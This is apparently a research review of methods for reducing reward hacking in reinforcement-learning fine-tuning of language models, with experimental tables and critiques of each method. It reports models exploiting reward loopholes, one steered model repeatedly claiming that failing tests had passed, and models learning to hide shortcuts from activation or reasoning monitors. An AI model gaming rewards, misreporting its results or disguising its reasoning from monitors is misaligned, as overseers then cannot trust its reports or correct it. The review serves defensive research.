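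They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measuring true reward on problems without it. The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient regularization of Ackermann and colleagues, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which also favors flat maxima.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
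|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, as the policy came to rely on the loophole. Gradient regularization and SAM delayed this slightly. Projection at rank 5 or 10 delayed it until about step 200, and at rank 1 the reward had still not reached that level after 400 steps.

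The peak scores are much closer together than the final scores. A developer who could stop ordinary training at its peak would lose at most 0.036 of true reward compared with the best projected run. The main benefit of projection is that the developer doesn't need to know when that peak occurs.

Some of the delay may come from slower training, because the projection discards most of every gradient. The projected policies still learned, reaching peaks at least as high as those of ordinary training. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same rank would show how much the choice of directions matters, but the experiment did not include this control. Every run used a KL weight of 0.001, so the results do not show how projection compares with a stronger KL penalty. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

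Projecting updates onto a list of permitted directions restricts them more than removing a list of forbidden ones. In a weight matrix with 2,000 output dimensions, permitting ten directions leaves ten in which the output can change, while forbidding ten leaves 1,990. A forbidden list therefore allows useful skills that projection would block, but it also allows every unlisted exploit. Projection can still let exploits through, since an exploit may use the same output directions as honest work. This may be why the larger subspaces stopped preventing exploitation sooner. The swap argument does not rule out projection, because the clean data provide outside information about correctness.

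Developers can also let the model learn an exploit in one part of its network, then remove that part. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines unwanted behavior to a removable adapter. The paper first found that reward penalties and filtering left high rates of exploitation that the monitor could not detect.

### Penalizing a shortcut direction during training

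In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) penalize a single forbidden direction. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair describes getting a good score by a shortcut, and the other describes doing the work properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get the shortcut direction, which ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

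Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B were trained with GRPO on programming problems where a model could earn full reward without solving the problem. Activation along a direction representing shortcuts rose as exploitation became more common. A randomly chosen exploitative answer had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was between 51% and 57%, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked exploitation less closely than the shortcut direction.

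Training might have changed what the direction represents, so Wu and Tang extracted it again from the trained models. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original model's direction, whether or not the exploit had been available, so Wu and Tang could use one fixed direction throughout training. But neither run penalized the direction, so the result does not show that it stays reliable once the policy gains reward by avoiding it.

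The penalty depends on z, the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. Answers below the average keep their full reward r. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two versions:

additive: r − α · z

multiplicative: r · (1 − α · σ(z))

Both versions of the penalty used α = 2 in the main experiments. The highest possible reward was 3.5, and an honest program that compiled but failed the tests received 0.5. With z = 1, an exploit that would otherwise receive the full 3.5 gets 1.5 under the additive version, more than the honest failure, and −1.6 under the multiplicative version. Wu and Tang describe the multiplicative version as a discount, but at α = 2 it makes the reward negative whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then above one half. At α = 1 the same exploit would keep 0.9 points, which probably explains why Phi-4-mini exploited the environment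 84.0% of the time at α = 1 but only 24.9% at α = 2.

The table shows how often each trained model exploited the environment when it could, and its accuracy on test problems when it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploitation | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: exploitation | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
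| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Models trained without access to the exploit reached accuracies of 15.2% and 6.8%, so the multiplicative penalty preserved most of the benefit of honest training. In that exploit-free setting, the penalty lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 0.2 points, even though it can cancel the reward for a correct answer with an above-average shortcut score. An LLM judge given only the answers reduced exploitation almost as much. Any reasonably accurate detector may therefore provide much of the gain, with the internal direction adding a smaller improvement.

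All these runs used a KL weight of 0.001. Wu and Tang did not test a weight as high as 0.05, which Zhao and colleagues used to stop a similar exploit.

### Whether the directions cause exploitation

A reward penalty uses the direction only to identify which answers to penalize, so it can work even if the direction doesn't help cause exploitation. Removing the direction from the activations tests whether it does. When Wu and Tang removed it while Phi-4-mini generated its training answers, exploitation fell from 99.9% to 72.3%, so the direction seems to contribute to exploitation without being necessary for it. They suggest that the model learned during training to exploit the reward model without relying on the removed direction.

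The evidence behind trusted-direction projection is only correlational. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the weight changes at step 20 with that at step 80. The average similarity between the two was around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in an exploitative one. But exploitation had taken over by about step 50, so the change in direction could be a result of it. The projection's success is better evidence that update directions matter, but without a random-subspace control it does not prove that these particular directions do.

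Steering is a more direct test, in which researchers add or subtract a direction while a model works and see whether its behavior changes. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks, with no examples of exploitation, to build a direction for a task going badly. Subtracting it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's exploitation rate from 97% to 39% on a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. On another, adding it raised the rate from 41% to 87%.

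It is less clear whether this influence matters in ordinary use. The natural rise in activation before an exploit was only about a tenth as large as the steering that produced these effects. At some point, 73% of honest runs also reached the activation level typical of exploitative runs. In GPT-OSS-20B, another model, the direction distinguished exploitation from honest success but not from honest failure.

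Doubling the amount subtracted brought exploitation to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A developer who looked only at the exploitation rate would have missed these false reports. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the computation behind them.

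The choice of contrast also affects what a direction captures. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, extracted one direction from passages in which a coding agent decided to exploit a test and another from passages in which it declined. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage come when the agent is about to finish its turn. A penalty on the first direction would therefore also fall on honest refusals, at about a third of the strength. Subtracting one direction from the other removes the shared part. Meek and colleagues then capped activations along the result:

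h′ = h − max(0, v·h − t) · v

where v is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, and t is a threshold below which nothing changes. The cap reduced exploitation in coding, and directions from coding also reduced it in tasks written in ordinary language, which is further evidence of a causal role.

Meek and colleagues apply the cap only after training. They warn that a capable model trained against a monitor of its activations can learn to disguise them. Wu and Tang's penalty creates an incentive to do this, because an exploit with a low shortcut score keeps its full reward. The large fall in exploitation suggests that Wu and Tang's small models did not often find such exploits within 200 training steps, but a larger model, or one trained for longer, might.

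## Experiments on exploitation moving to unpenalized features

In the linear model, penalizing one exploit makes another worse when the two are negatively correlated. To see whether this happens in real training, experimenters have to measure features that their correction does not target.

### Classifying the effects of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original proxy reward and one on the corrected reward, with the same reference model and KL weight. They check whether the correction changed the average true reward and whether it changed the average of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it carries no information about quality once the other features are known.

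| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Relocation can occur in any cell of the right-hand column. A length penalty may improve answers overall while making them somewhat overconfident, which would be success with side effects. If the overconfidence cancels or outweighs the improvement, the outcome is substitution.

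The table counts any change a penalty causes in another spurious feature as a side effect, even a decrease. In the ordinary sense, exploitation has moved to another feature only if that feature is exploited more often.

The labels also depend on which features the experimenters measure. If exploitation moves to an unmeasured feature and the true reward falls, the result will look like overcorrection. Real overcorrection can come from applying the right correction too strongly or from removing useful information. To distinguish these causes, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the correction at partial strengths. If a weaker correction raises the true reward, the original was too strong; otherwise, the feature probably carried useful information.

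### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for relocation in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a fixed charge for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The experiments used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. All twelve runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.02.

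They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it give both an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Another language model graded the answers. A separate test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
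| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence was uninformative.

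At λ = 8, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. These changes were statistically significant, although the accuracy estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52). The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but near the limit of what four seeds could detect. Sycophancy, measured by the policy's tendency to abandon a correct answer under pressure, did not change significantly.

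The policies trained at λ = 0 were as accurate and as well calibrated as the original model, so reward fine-tuning alone did not cause the damage. These policies also barely exploited length, with answers only 12 tokens longer than the original model's, perhaps because training cut every answer off at 256 tokens. The penalty at λ = 8 removed more than this padding, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. At λ = 4, answers were close to the original length and the loss of accuracy was much smaller. A squared drift penalty centered on the original length would have resisted shortening below that length, so this experiment is weaker evidence against it than against a fixed penalty per token.

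The KL penalty did not prevent the harm, but it was weak relative to the length penalty. At λ = 8, one extra token lowers the reward by 0.08 points. If two answers differ only by that token and are equally likely under the reference model, the shorter one would be exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, times as likely as the longer one under the optimal policy. The real effect was much smaller because actual training stops far short of this optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The experiment shows that exploitation can move to unpenalized features while a KL penalty is active, but every run used the same β, so it did not test whether a stronger KL penalty would have stopped this.

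### Relocation or overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They attribute it to two factors: reward models tend to score confident answers highly, and a length penalty removes the hedging that would otherwise limit confidence. They treat the stable MMLU score as a sign that the policy did not suffer a general loss of ability.

Overcorrection could explain much of the accuracy loss, though. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence, and stating a confidence of 84% instead of 80% does not make a guess wrong. The penalty may have discouraged the policy from working through what it knew before answering, in which case length carried useful information. MMLU would not reveal this because its answers are single letters, which leave almost nothing to shorten.

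The partial-strength test also supports this, since neither λ = 4 nor λ = 8 improved accuracy. But it is not decisive here, because the unpenalized policy had so little padding that even an ideal length penalty could have helped only slightly, and because nobody tested values below 4.

The table of outcomes cannot show whether relocation or overcorrection lowered accuracy, because it assigns the label "substitution" whenever another spurious feature changes and the true reward does not rise, whether or not that change caused the loss. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test directly whether the reward favored confidence more strongly after the penalty. They also did not measure refusals. A run that penalized length while holding confidence at its original level would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, relocation would be the better explanation,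 and if it stayed low, overcorrection would be. The rise in confidence is good evidence that a length penalty has side effects, but it is much less clear that those side effects made the answers wrong.

Other results make it plausible that exploitation moves to unpenalized features. A separate audit of the same Skywork reward model, described by Lamparth and colleagues, found 10 attributes that raised its score but lowered a stronger language model's evaluation. They included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A policy that can no longer gain by padding therefore still has other exploits available. In an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, a similar length penalty did not stop answers from getting worse late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive caution. However, they showed the excessive caution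 only through examples and did not compare how often it occurred with and without the penalty.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. The GRPO runs showed no clear rise in sycophancy, but they tested whether the policy gave up a correct answer when challenged, not whether it endorsed a person's behavior.

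### Two debiasing methods under selection

A correction can also fail because the measurement behind it does not match the comparisons used in optimization. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with two published corrections for length. One, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. The other, by Huang and colleagues, pools answers to many prompts, fits a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtracts that curve from every score.

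Pooling answers from different prompts can create a bias where none existed. Suppose two answers to a simple question have 50 and 60 words and both score 1, while two essays written for another prompt have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.4 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the 600-word essay score about 0.4 points less than the 500-word one, so selection now favors the shorter essay even though the two originally scored the same.

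Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, before and after the corrections. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers selected after each correction with those selected before it, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Reward–length correlation within prompts, before | After calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
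|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Across all answers pooled, calibration cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, three of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers more strongly than they had favored longer ones before. Calibration lowered the win rate for two models, raised it slightly for two and left one essentially unchanged.

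On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the same calibration left all five models preferring longer answers, the opposite of the preference it produced on the other set of prompts. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing the length direction worked better, as it had in Fein and colleagues' own test. It brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for every model, but less measured bias did not guarantee better answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest loss in the table even though its correlation had nearly disappeared, while the calibrated Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved slightly despite having the strongest remaining bias.

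Most of these effects are small, and Lamparth and colleagues used the default calibration strength for every reward model. They also measured no features other than length, so the test can't show whether the losses came from exploitation moving to other features or from overcorrection. The test is good evidence that designers should measure a bias within prompts, because selection and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt.

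Exploitation that moves to unpenalized features is harder to notice when the penalty falls on the evidence of an exploit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly stated shortcuts decreased, while unstated ones increased.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

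If exploits keep changing, designers can change the penalties too. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this with a method called Dynalize. It keeps the original reward model and adds a list of rules that grows and shrinks during training:

1. For each of 32 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses, and the reward model scores them.
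2. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads a sample of 32 responses, each marked as above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits in the above-average ones, since training is about to reinforce them.
3. If it finds a habit in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A second pass discards the rule if an existing one already covers the habit.
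4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against all the current rules.
5. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled responses breaks it, and it can return later.

The reward becomes

r(x, y) − λ · (number of rules broken), with λ = 0.5

A response that scores 2 but breaks two rules has its score reduced to 1, so it ranks below a response that scores 1.3 and breaks none. The search for new rules runs in the background without delaying training.

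Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks in which software cannot check quality, counseling and story writing. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with and without the evolving penalties, using the same KL regularizer both times. The held-out metrics were MindEval, which rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The "late" columns average checkpoints from the last 50 steps.

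| Task and training | Proxy reward, late | Benchmark, peak | Benchmark, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without the penalties, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. The patterns also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never received. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum the writing prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

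Dynalize reduced these habits. More than 90% of the unpenalized counseling policy's replies broke at least one of the rules found during the Dynalize run, and replies broke more than four on average. Under Dynalize, the average was below two.

Dynalize's lead in counseling is 0.45 points late in training, but 0.23 when the methods are compared at their peaks, where a developer could have stopped ordinary training. Much of the late lead comes from the part of MindEval that penalizes repetitive and formulaic replies, which are faults that the rules describe. Dynalize scored 1.14 points higher on that part. It also led on the other four parts, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

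GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also served as the benchmark judge, so its scores could have been biased toward Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counseling conversations, and Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 with one and 0.64 with the other. They report no such check for story writing. They also did not compare Dynalize with a stronger KL penalty or with the same number of irrelevant rules, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from identifying the right habits.

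### New exploits after retraining the reward model

Developers could train the reward model to score the habits lower instead of penalizing them while training the generative model. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counseling with about 15,000 new pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply broke no rules and scored high with the original reward model, while the rejected reply broke at least one rule. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training set and trained a new reward model.

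The new model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, almost the same as the original's 78.5%. When a policy was trained against the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

Dynalize found 15 habits in this run, and Baldo and colleagues describe most of them as different from the earlier ones. Some, such as asking several questions at once or repeating what the person had just said, closely resemble earlier habits. Others are new. The first run's rules mostly described saying too much, but one new rule was against replies so short they seemed dismissive, such as "Night." The retraining may have caused this by teaching the reward model to prefer replies without elaboration. Fein and colleagues saw a similar reversal in newer reward models.

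The problem persisted in longer conversations. In one experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the policy's earlier replies, which should make repetition easier to detect. Without the added penalties, the benchmark score still fell late in training. Some of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and lists of options.

### Retraining a video reward model alongside the generator

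A reward model trained only before fine-tuning has no examples of the exploits that emerge as the policy changes. CoRe (Su, Han and colleagues, *CORE*, 2026) retrains the reward model throughout fine-tuning so that its training data always includes recent examples. Unlike Dynalize, CoRe does not need a description of the exploits.

The method is for video generators that work on a compressed version of each video. Scoring this compressed version avoids converting every result to pixels, but Su and colleagues found such reward models very easy to exploit. In one run against a fixed reward model, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28% and image quality declined. This happened even though training included a penalty for forgetting real videos. Without that penalty, the videos began to blur after about 15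 steps.

CoRe starts each round with a prompt and two real videos for it, one good and one poor. The reward model takes up to ten training steps, each with a newly generated video. If ℓ is its raw score, the loss is

log(1 + exp(ℓ(generated) − ℓ(good))) + 0.5 · log(1 + exp(ℓ(poor) − ℓ(good)))

Each term is a Bradley–Terry loss. The first trains the reward model to score the good real video above the generated one. With this term alone, the model could simply learn to recognize generated videos, so the second term also trains it to distinguish good real videos from poor ones.

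The generator then takes one step. Its main loss is

max(0, ℓ(good) − ℓ(generated))

which becomes zero once the generated video scores as high as the good real one. Two further terms keep the generator close to real data. One penalizes distance between the reward model's internal features for the generated and real videos, and the other is the ordinary pretraining loss. Both are broad restraints, so CoRe combines an updated reward with uniform penalties.

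Retraining the reward model was not enough without these restraints. Su and colleagues also ran versions with a fixed high target score and no feature penalty. In these versions, the share of videos with motion rose to between 84% and 90%, then fell to between 17% and 19%. Scores for consistency between frames rose as motion fell, since an almost motionless video is very consistent.

After 100 more training steps from a common starting point, 57% of videos had motion with the fixed target. Replacing that target with the score of the matching real video raised the share to 69%, about the same as for the original generator. Adding the feature penalty raised it to between 82% and 85%, but image quality fell from about 66 to 61, and subjects changed more from frame to frame. Su and colleagues suggest that the generator was copying the motion and the lower image quality of the training videos.

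The CoRe paper reports that CoRe raised the total score on VBench, a video quality benchmark not used in training, from 83.96 to 84.92. Its results on the six measures used to study the method's parts are less consistent. In the main results, CoRe averages 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. However, the detailed list of runs includes two versions of CoRe at the same step, averaging 81.0 and 81.4. By those figures, CoRe changed the balance between motion and image quality without improving the average.

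The experiment is also too short to show that CoRe prevents collapse indefinitely. Its results come from step 600, and the slower of the unrestrained runs collapsed sometime between steps 400 and 750.

### The cost of keeping up

Both methods replace some human work with computation. Over 200 steps, Dynalize needs about 40 searches for new rules and more than 100,000 judgments, one for each response. The judge has about as many parameters as the policy, so this adds substantial computation, although Baldo and colleagues do not report how much it slowed training. They argue that Dynalize still uses fewer resources than retraining the reward model and restarting the policy's training.

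CoRe took about two hours on four H100 processors for a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. That is little compute, but each generator update requires up to ten extra generated videos for the reward model, and producing them will take more compute with larger generators. CoRe also needs real videos that someone has already sorted into better and worse.

Neither experiment shows that exploitation stops moving to unpenalized features. In counseling, Dynalize added 11 new rules in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, the last at step 187. In story writing, the number fell from 11 to 4. A new rule does not always mean a new exploit. Five of the 20 counseling rules describe some form of explaining, unasked, why a technique works. Either the policy kept finding variants of the same habit or the check for duplicates missed the overlap. If the check missed it, the penalty for a single unwanted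 explanation could be as high as 2.5 points.

Most of these habits were also common without the penalties, so the penalties did not necessarily cause exploitation to move to them. The policy may have found them one after another. Clear evidence of such a move would be a habit that became more common than in the unpenalized run only after a penalty suppressed a different habit.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme experiment, which trained models to earn rewards under simulated regulations and added a new rule whenever a model found a loophole. In five simulations extended to 100 rounds, the best scores usually came early, but the models kept finding new loopholes without reaching a natural stopping point. Some later strategies obeyed the wording of the new rules but exploited the same underlying weakness. Making the penalties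 up to 20 times heavier mostly delayed the first loophole. The reward included a bonus for beating the previous best score, which probably encouraged more persistent searching than ordinary fine-tuning does.

Dynalize can penalize a habit only after it appears in responses to several prompts and GLM 5.2 identifies it as a fault. An exploit that the reward model scores highly and GLM 5.2 does not flag would therefore remain. Some exploitation appears to have remained, since Dynalize's benchmark scores fell after their peaks, from 3.92 to 3.80 in counseling and from 62.1 to 60.5 in writing. Developers would still have to watch a held-out metric and decide when to stop.

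CoRe's limit on the generator's target addresses the incentive more directly. Once a generated video scores as high as the real one, which was the case on 44% of the generator's training steps, raising its score further earns no extra reward. The limit also prevents the reward from pushing the generator to make videos better than the good examples it was given.

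## Surveys of published methods and what they measured

Lamparth and colleagues found the side effects of the length penalty in the GRPO experiment only because they measured confidence and accuracy as well as length. To see how often other researchers made such checks, they reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning for text. None reports enough to confirm that its correction removed a bias without moving exploitation elsewhere or discarding useful information.

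### The survey of 30 works

The survey covers methods that correct a reward model, its training data, or the loss used in preference optimization. Many target length. Some, such as combining several reward models, are broader and fit the classification only loosely.

For each work, Lamparth and colleagues looked for two measurements on the trained policy's own outputs: the change in true reward, as estimated by a held-out metric, and the changes in features that the correction did not target. They took these from the original paper, from later re-implementations and, for two methods, from their own tests. When a paper reported uncertainty, they counted a change only if it exceeded the noise. Otherwise they considered only its sign.

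| Evidence | Works | Outcomes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 | Overcorrection or harmful substitution |
| True reward rose, but other features were not adequately measured | 12 | Success, with or without side effects, or harm that the metric missed |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on true reward | 13 | Any outcome |

All five failures involve length, and two come from the same correction, balancing the preference data by length. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that a policy trained this way won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on one dataset but 57% on another. Bu and colleagues (2025) used the same correction as a baseline. The baseline policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning.

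In the third case, Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to preference optimization. At one KL weight, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. The last two cases are the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the direction removal by Fein and colleagues. Both showed a decline only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them.

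These cases show that length corrections can backfire, but five in thirty cannot be treated as a failure rate. Four of the five methods also helped or made no clear difference in other settings, and a paper that tests more settings has more chances to include one where the correction backfires.

The twelve works that reported gains probably improved their policies. In Shen and colleagues (2023), for example, people comparing answers preferred the corrected policy's 57% of the time, with ties counted as half. But only three of the twelve tracked any other feature of the policy's outputs. Two tracked only length, and the third tracked length and refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the 30 works measured how confident the policy's answers were.

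ODIN is among the twelve, and later attempts to reproduce its gains have been less successful. Bu and colleagues' version won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, although, unlike ODIN's developers, they did not match the two policies on length. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured length-adjusted win rates of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. Their ODIN policy also scored below the model it started from, so their re-implementation may have failed.

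The classification tracks only average feature values, so it misses changes in spread. It also treats a change smaller than the noise as no change, so a small, noisy study is more likely to appear free of side effects. Measuring many features, by contrast, makes false positives more likely. With ten independent features and a 5% significance threshold, at least one would appear to change by chance about 40% of the time.

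### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Researchers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by counting how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from relocation or overcorrection. Neither adding more kinds of test questions nor knowing the true reward of every answer in the set helps.

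The proof varies only the reference model and keeps the test set, the rewards, the correction and β fixed. Each answer has three normally distributed features with unit variance, which can represent length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the proxy is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length from that sum. The features are independent in the test set, but length may correlate with the other two in the reference model's outputs.

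By the linear model's drift formula, Σa/β, the correction changes confidence by −ρ/β and true reward by −τ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence and τ is the correlation between length and quality. The table uses β = 1.

| Reference model | ρ | τ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
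| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof sets ρ to +0.5 for B and C, which makes confidence fall. With the negative value used here, confidence rises, so exploitation does move from length to confidence.

Every test-set score is the same in all four cases because the test set doesn't depend on the reference model. Stopping the proxy from rewarding length improves quality for Model A, whose longer answers tend to be worse, but lowers it for Model D, whose longer answers tend to be better. The proof resembles Moya and colleagues' swap argument, but the missing information here is how the features of what the policy writes correlate with each other, not which answers are good.

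One way around the theorem is to use test answers from the reference model. If β is known, researchers can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would produce. This works poorly if the policy moves far from the reference model. In the linear model, 10,000 reference answers carry about as much information as 3,700 answers from the policy itself when training shifts the outputs by one standard deviation, and about as much as one answer when the shift is three standard deviations.

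The theorem shows only that test-set scores can fail, so they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a reward model's test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of answers picked by best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the quality of PPO policies. Designers can therefore use test-set scores to discard poor reward models, but not to guarantee that a correction works.

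Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the scores, which alter the effective strength of the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction, so that readers can distinguish a change of target from a change in the strength of optimization.

A second theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature on the outputs of both policies, with and without the correction. This nearly restates the definitions, because those averages define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, but it assumes a known true reward and a complete list of spurious features.

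### Audits of reward models

Fein and colleagues audited five reward models, four of which were near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found two biases not previously characterized in reward models, one involving answer order and the other involving the writing style of particular language models.

Moving the correct option to a different position in a multiple-choice prompt changed the results by 2% to 28%. Fein and colleagues measured the style bias by correlating the reward with the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer, relative to the median of the others. A policy could exploit this bias by drifting toward a favored model's phrasing, which would be hard to notice by reading its answers.

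The size of a bias can differ even between closely related reward models. In the sycophancy test, Skywork-Qwen-8B favored the user's wrong answer 24% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B 31%. The two went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models. The rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 58%.

A bias can also have opposite signs in two models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared an earlier Skywork model with ArmoRM, which combines 19 quality scores. Confident wording lowered the Skywork model's reward by 2.1 standard deviations and raised ArmoRM's by 2.4. Formatting also lowered one model's reward and raised the other's, each by about 0.9. Both models penalized sycophancy.

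These figures come from only two pairs of answers per feature, and Nadaf warns that effect sizes from such small samples are unstable. In the same paper, adding a "confidence" direction to the Skywork model's activations raised its reward, although confident wording had lowered it. The direction may have captured something other than confidence, since a "hedging" direction raised the reward almost as much. The comparison is a reason to check the sign of a bias in each reward model, but it is weak evidence of the sign in these two.

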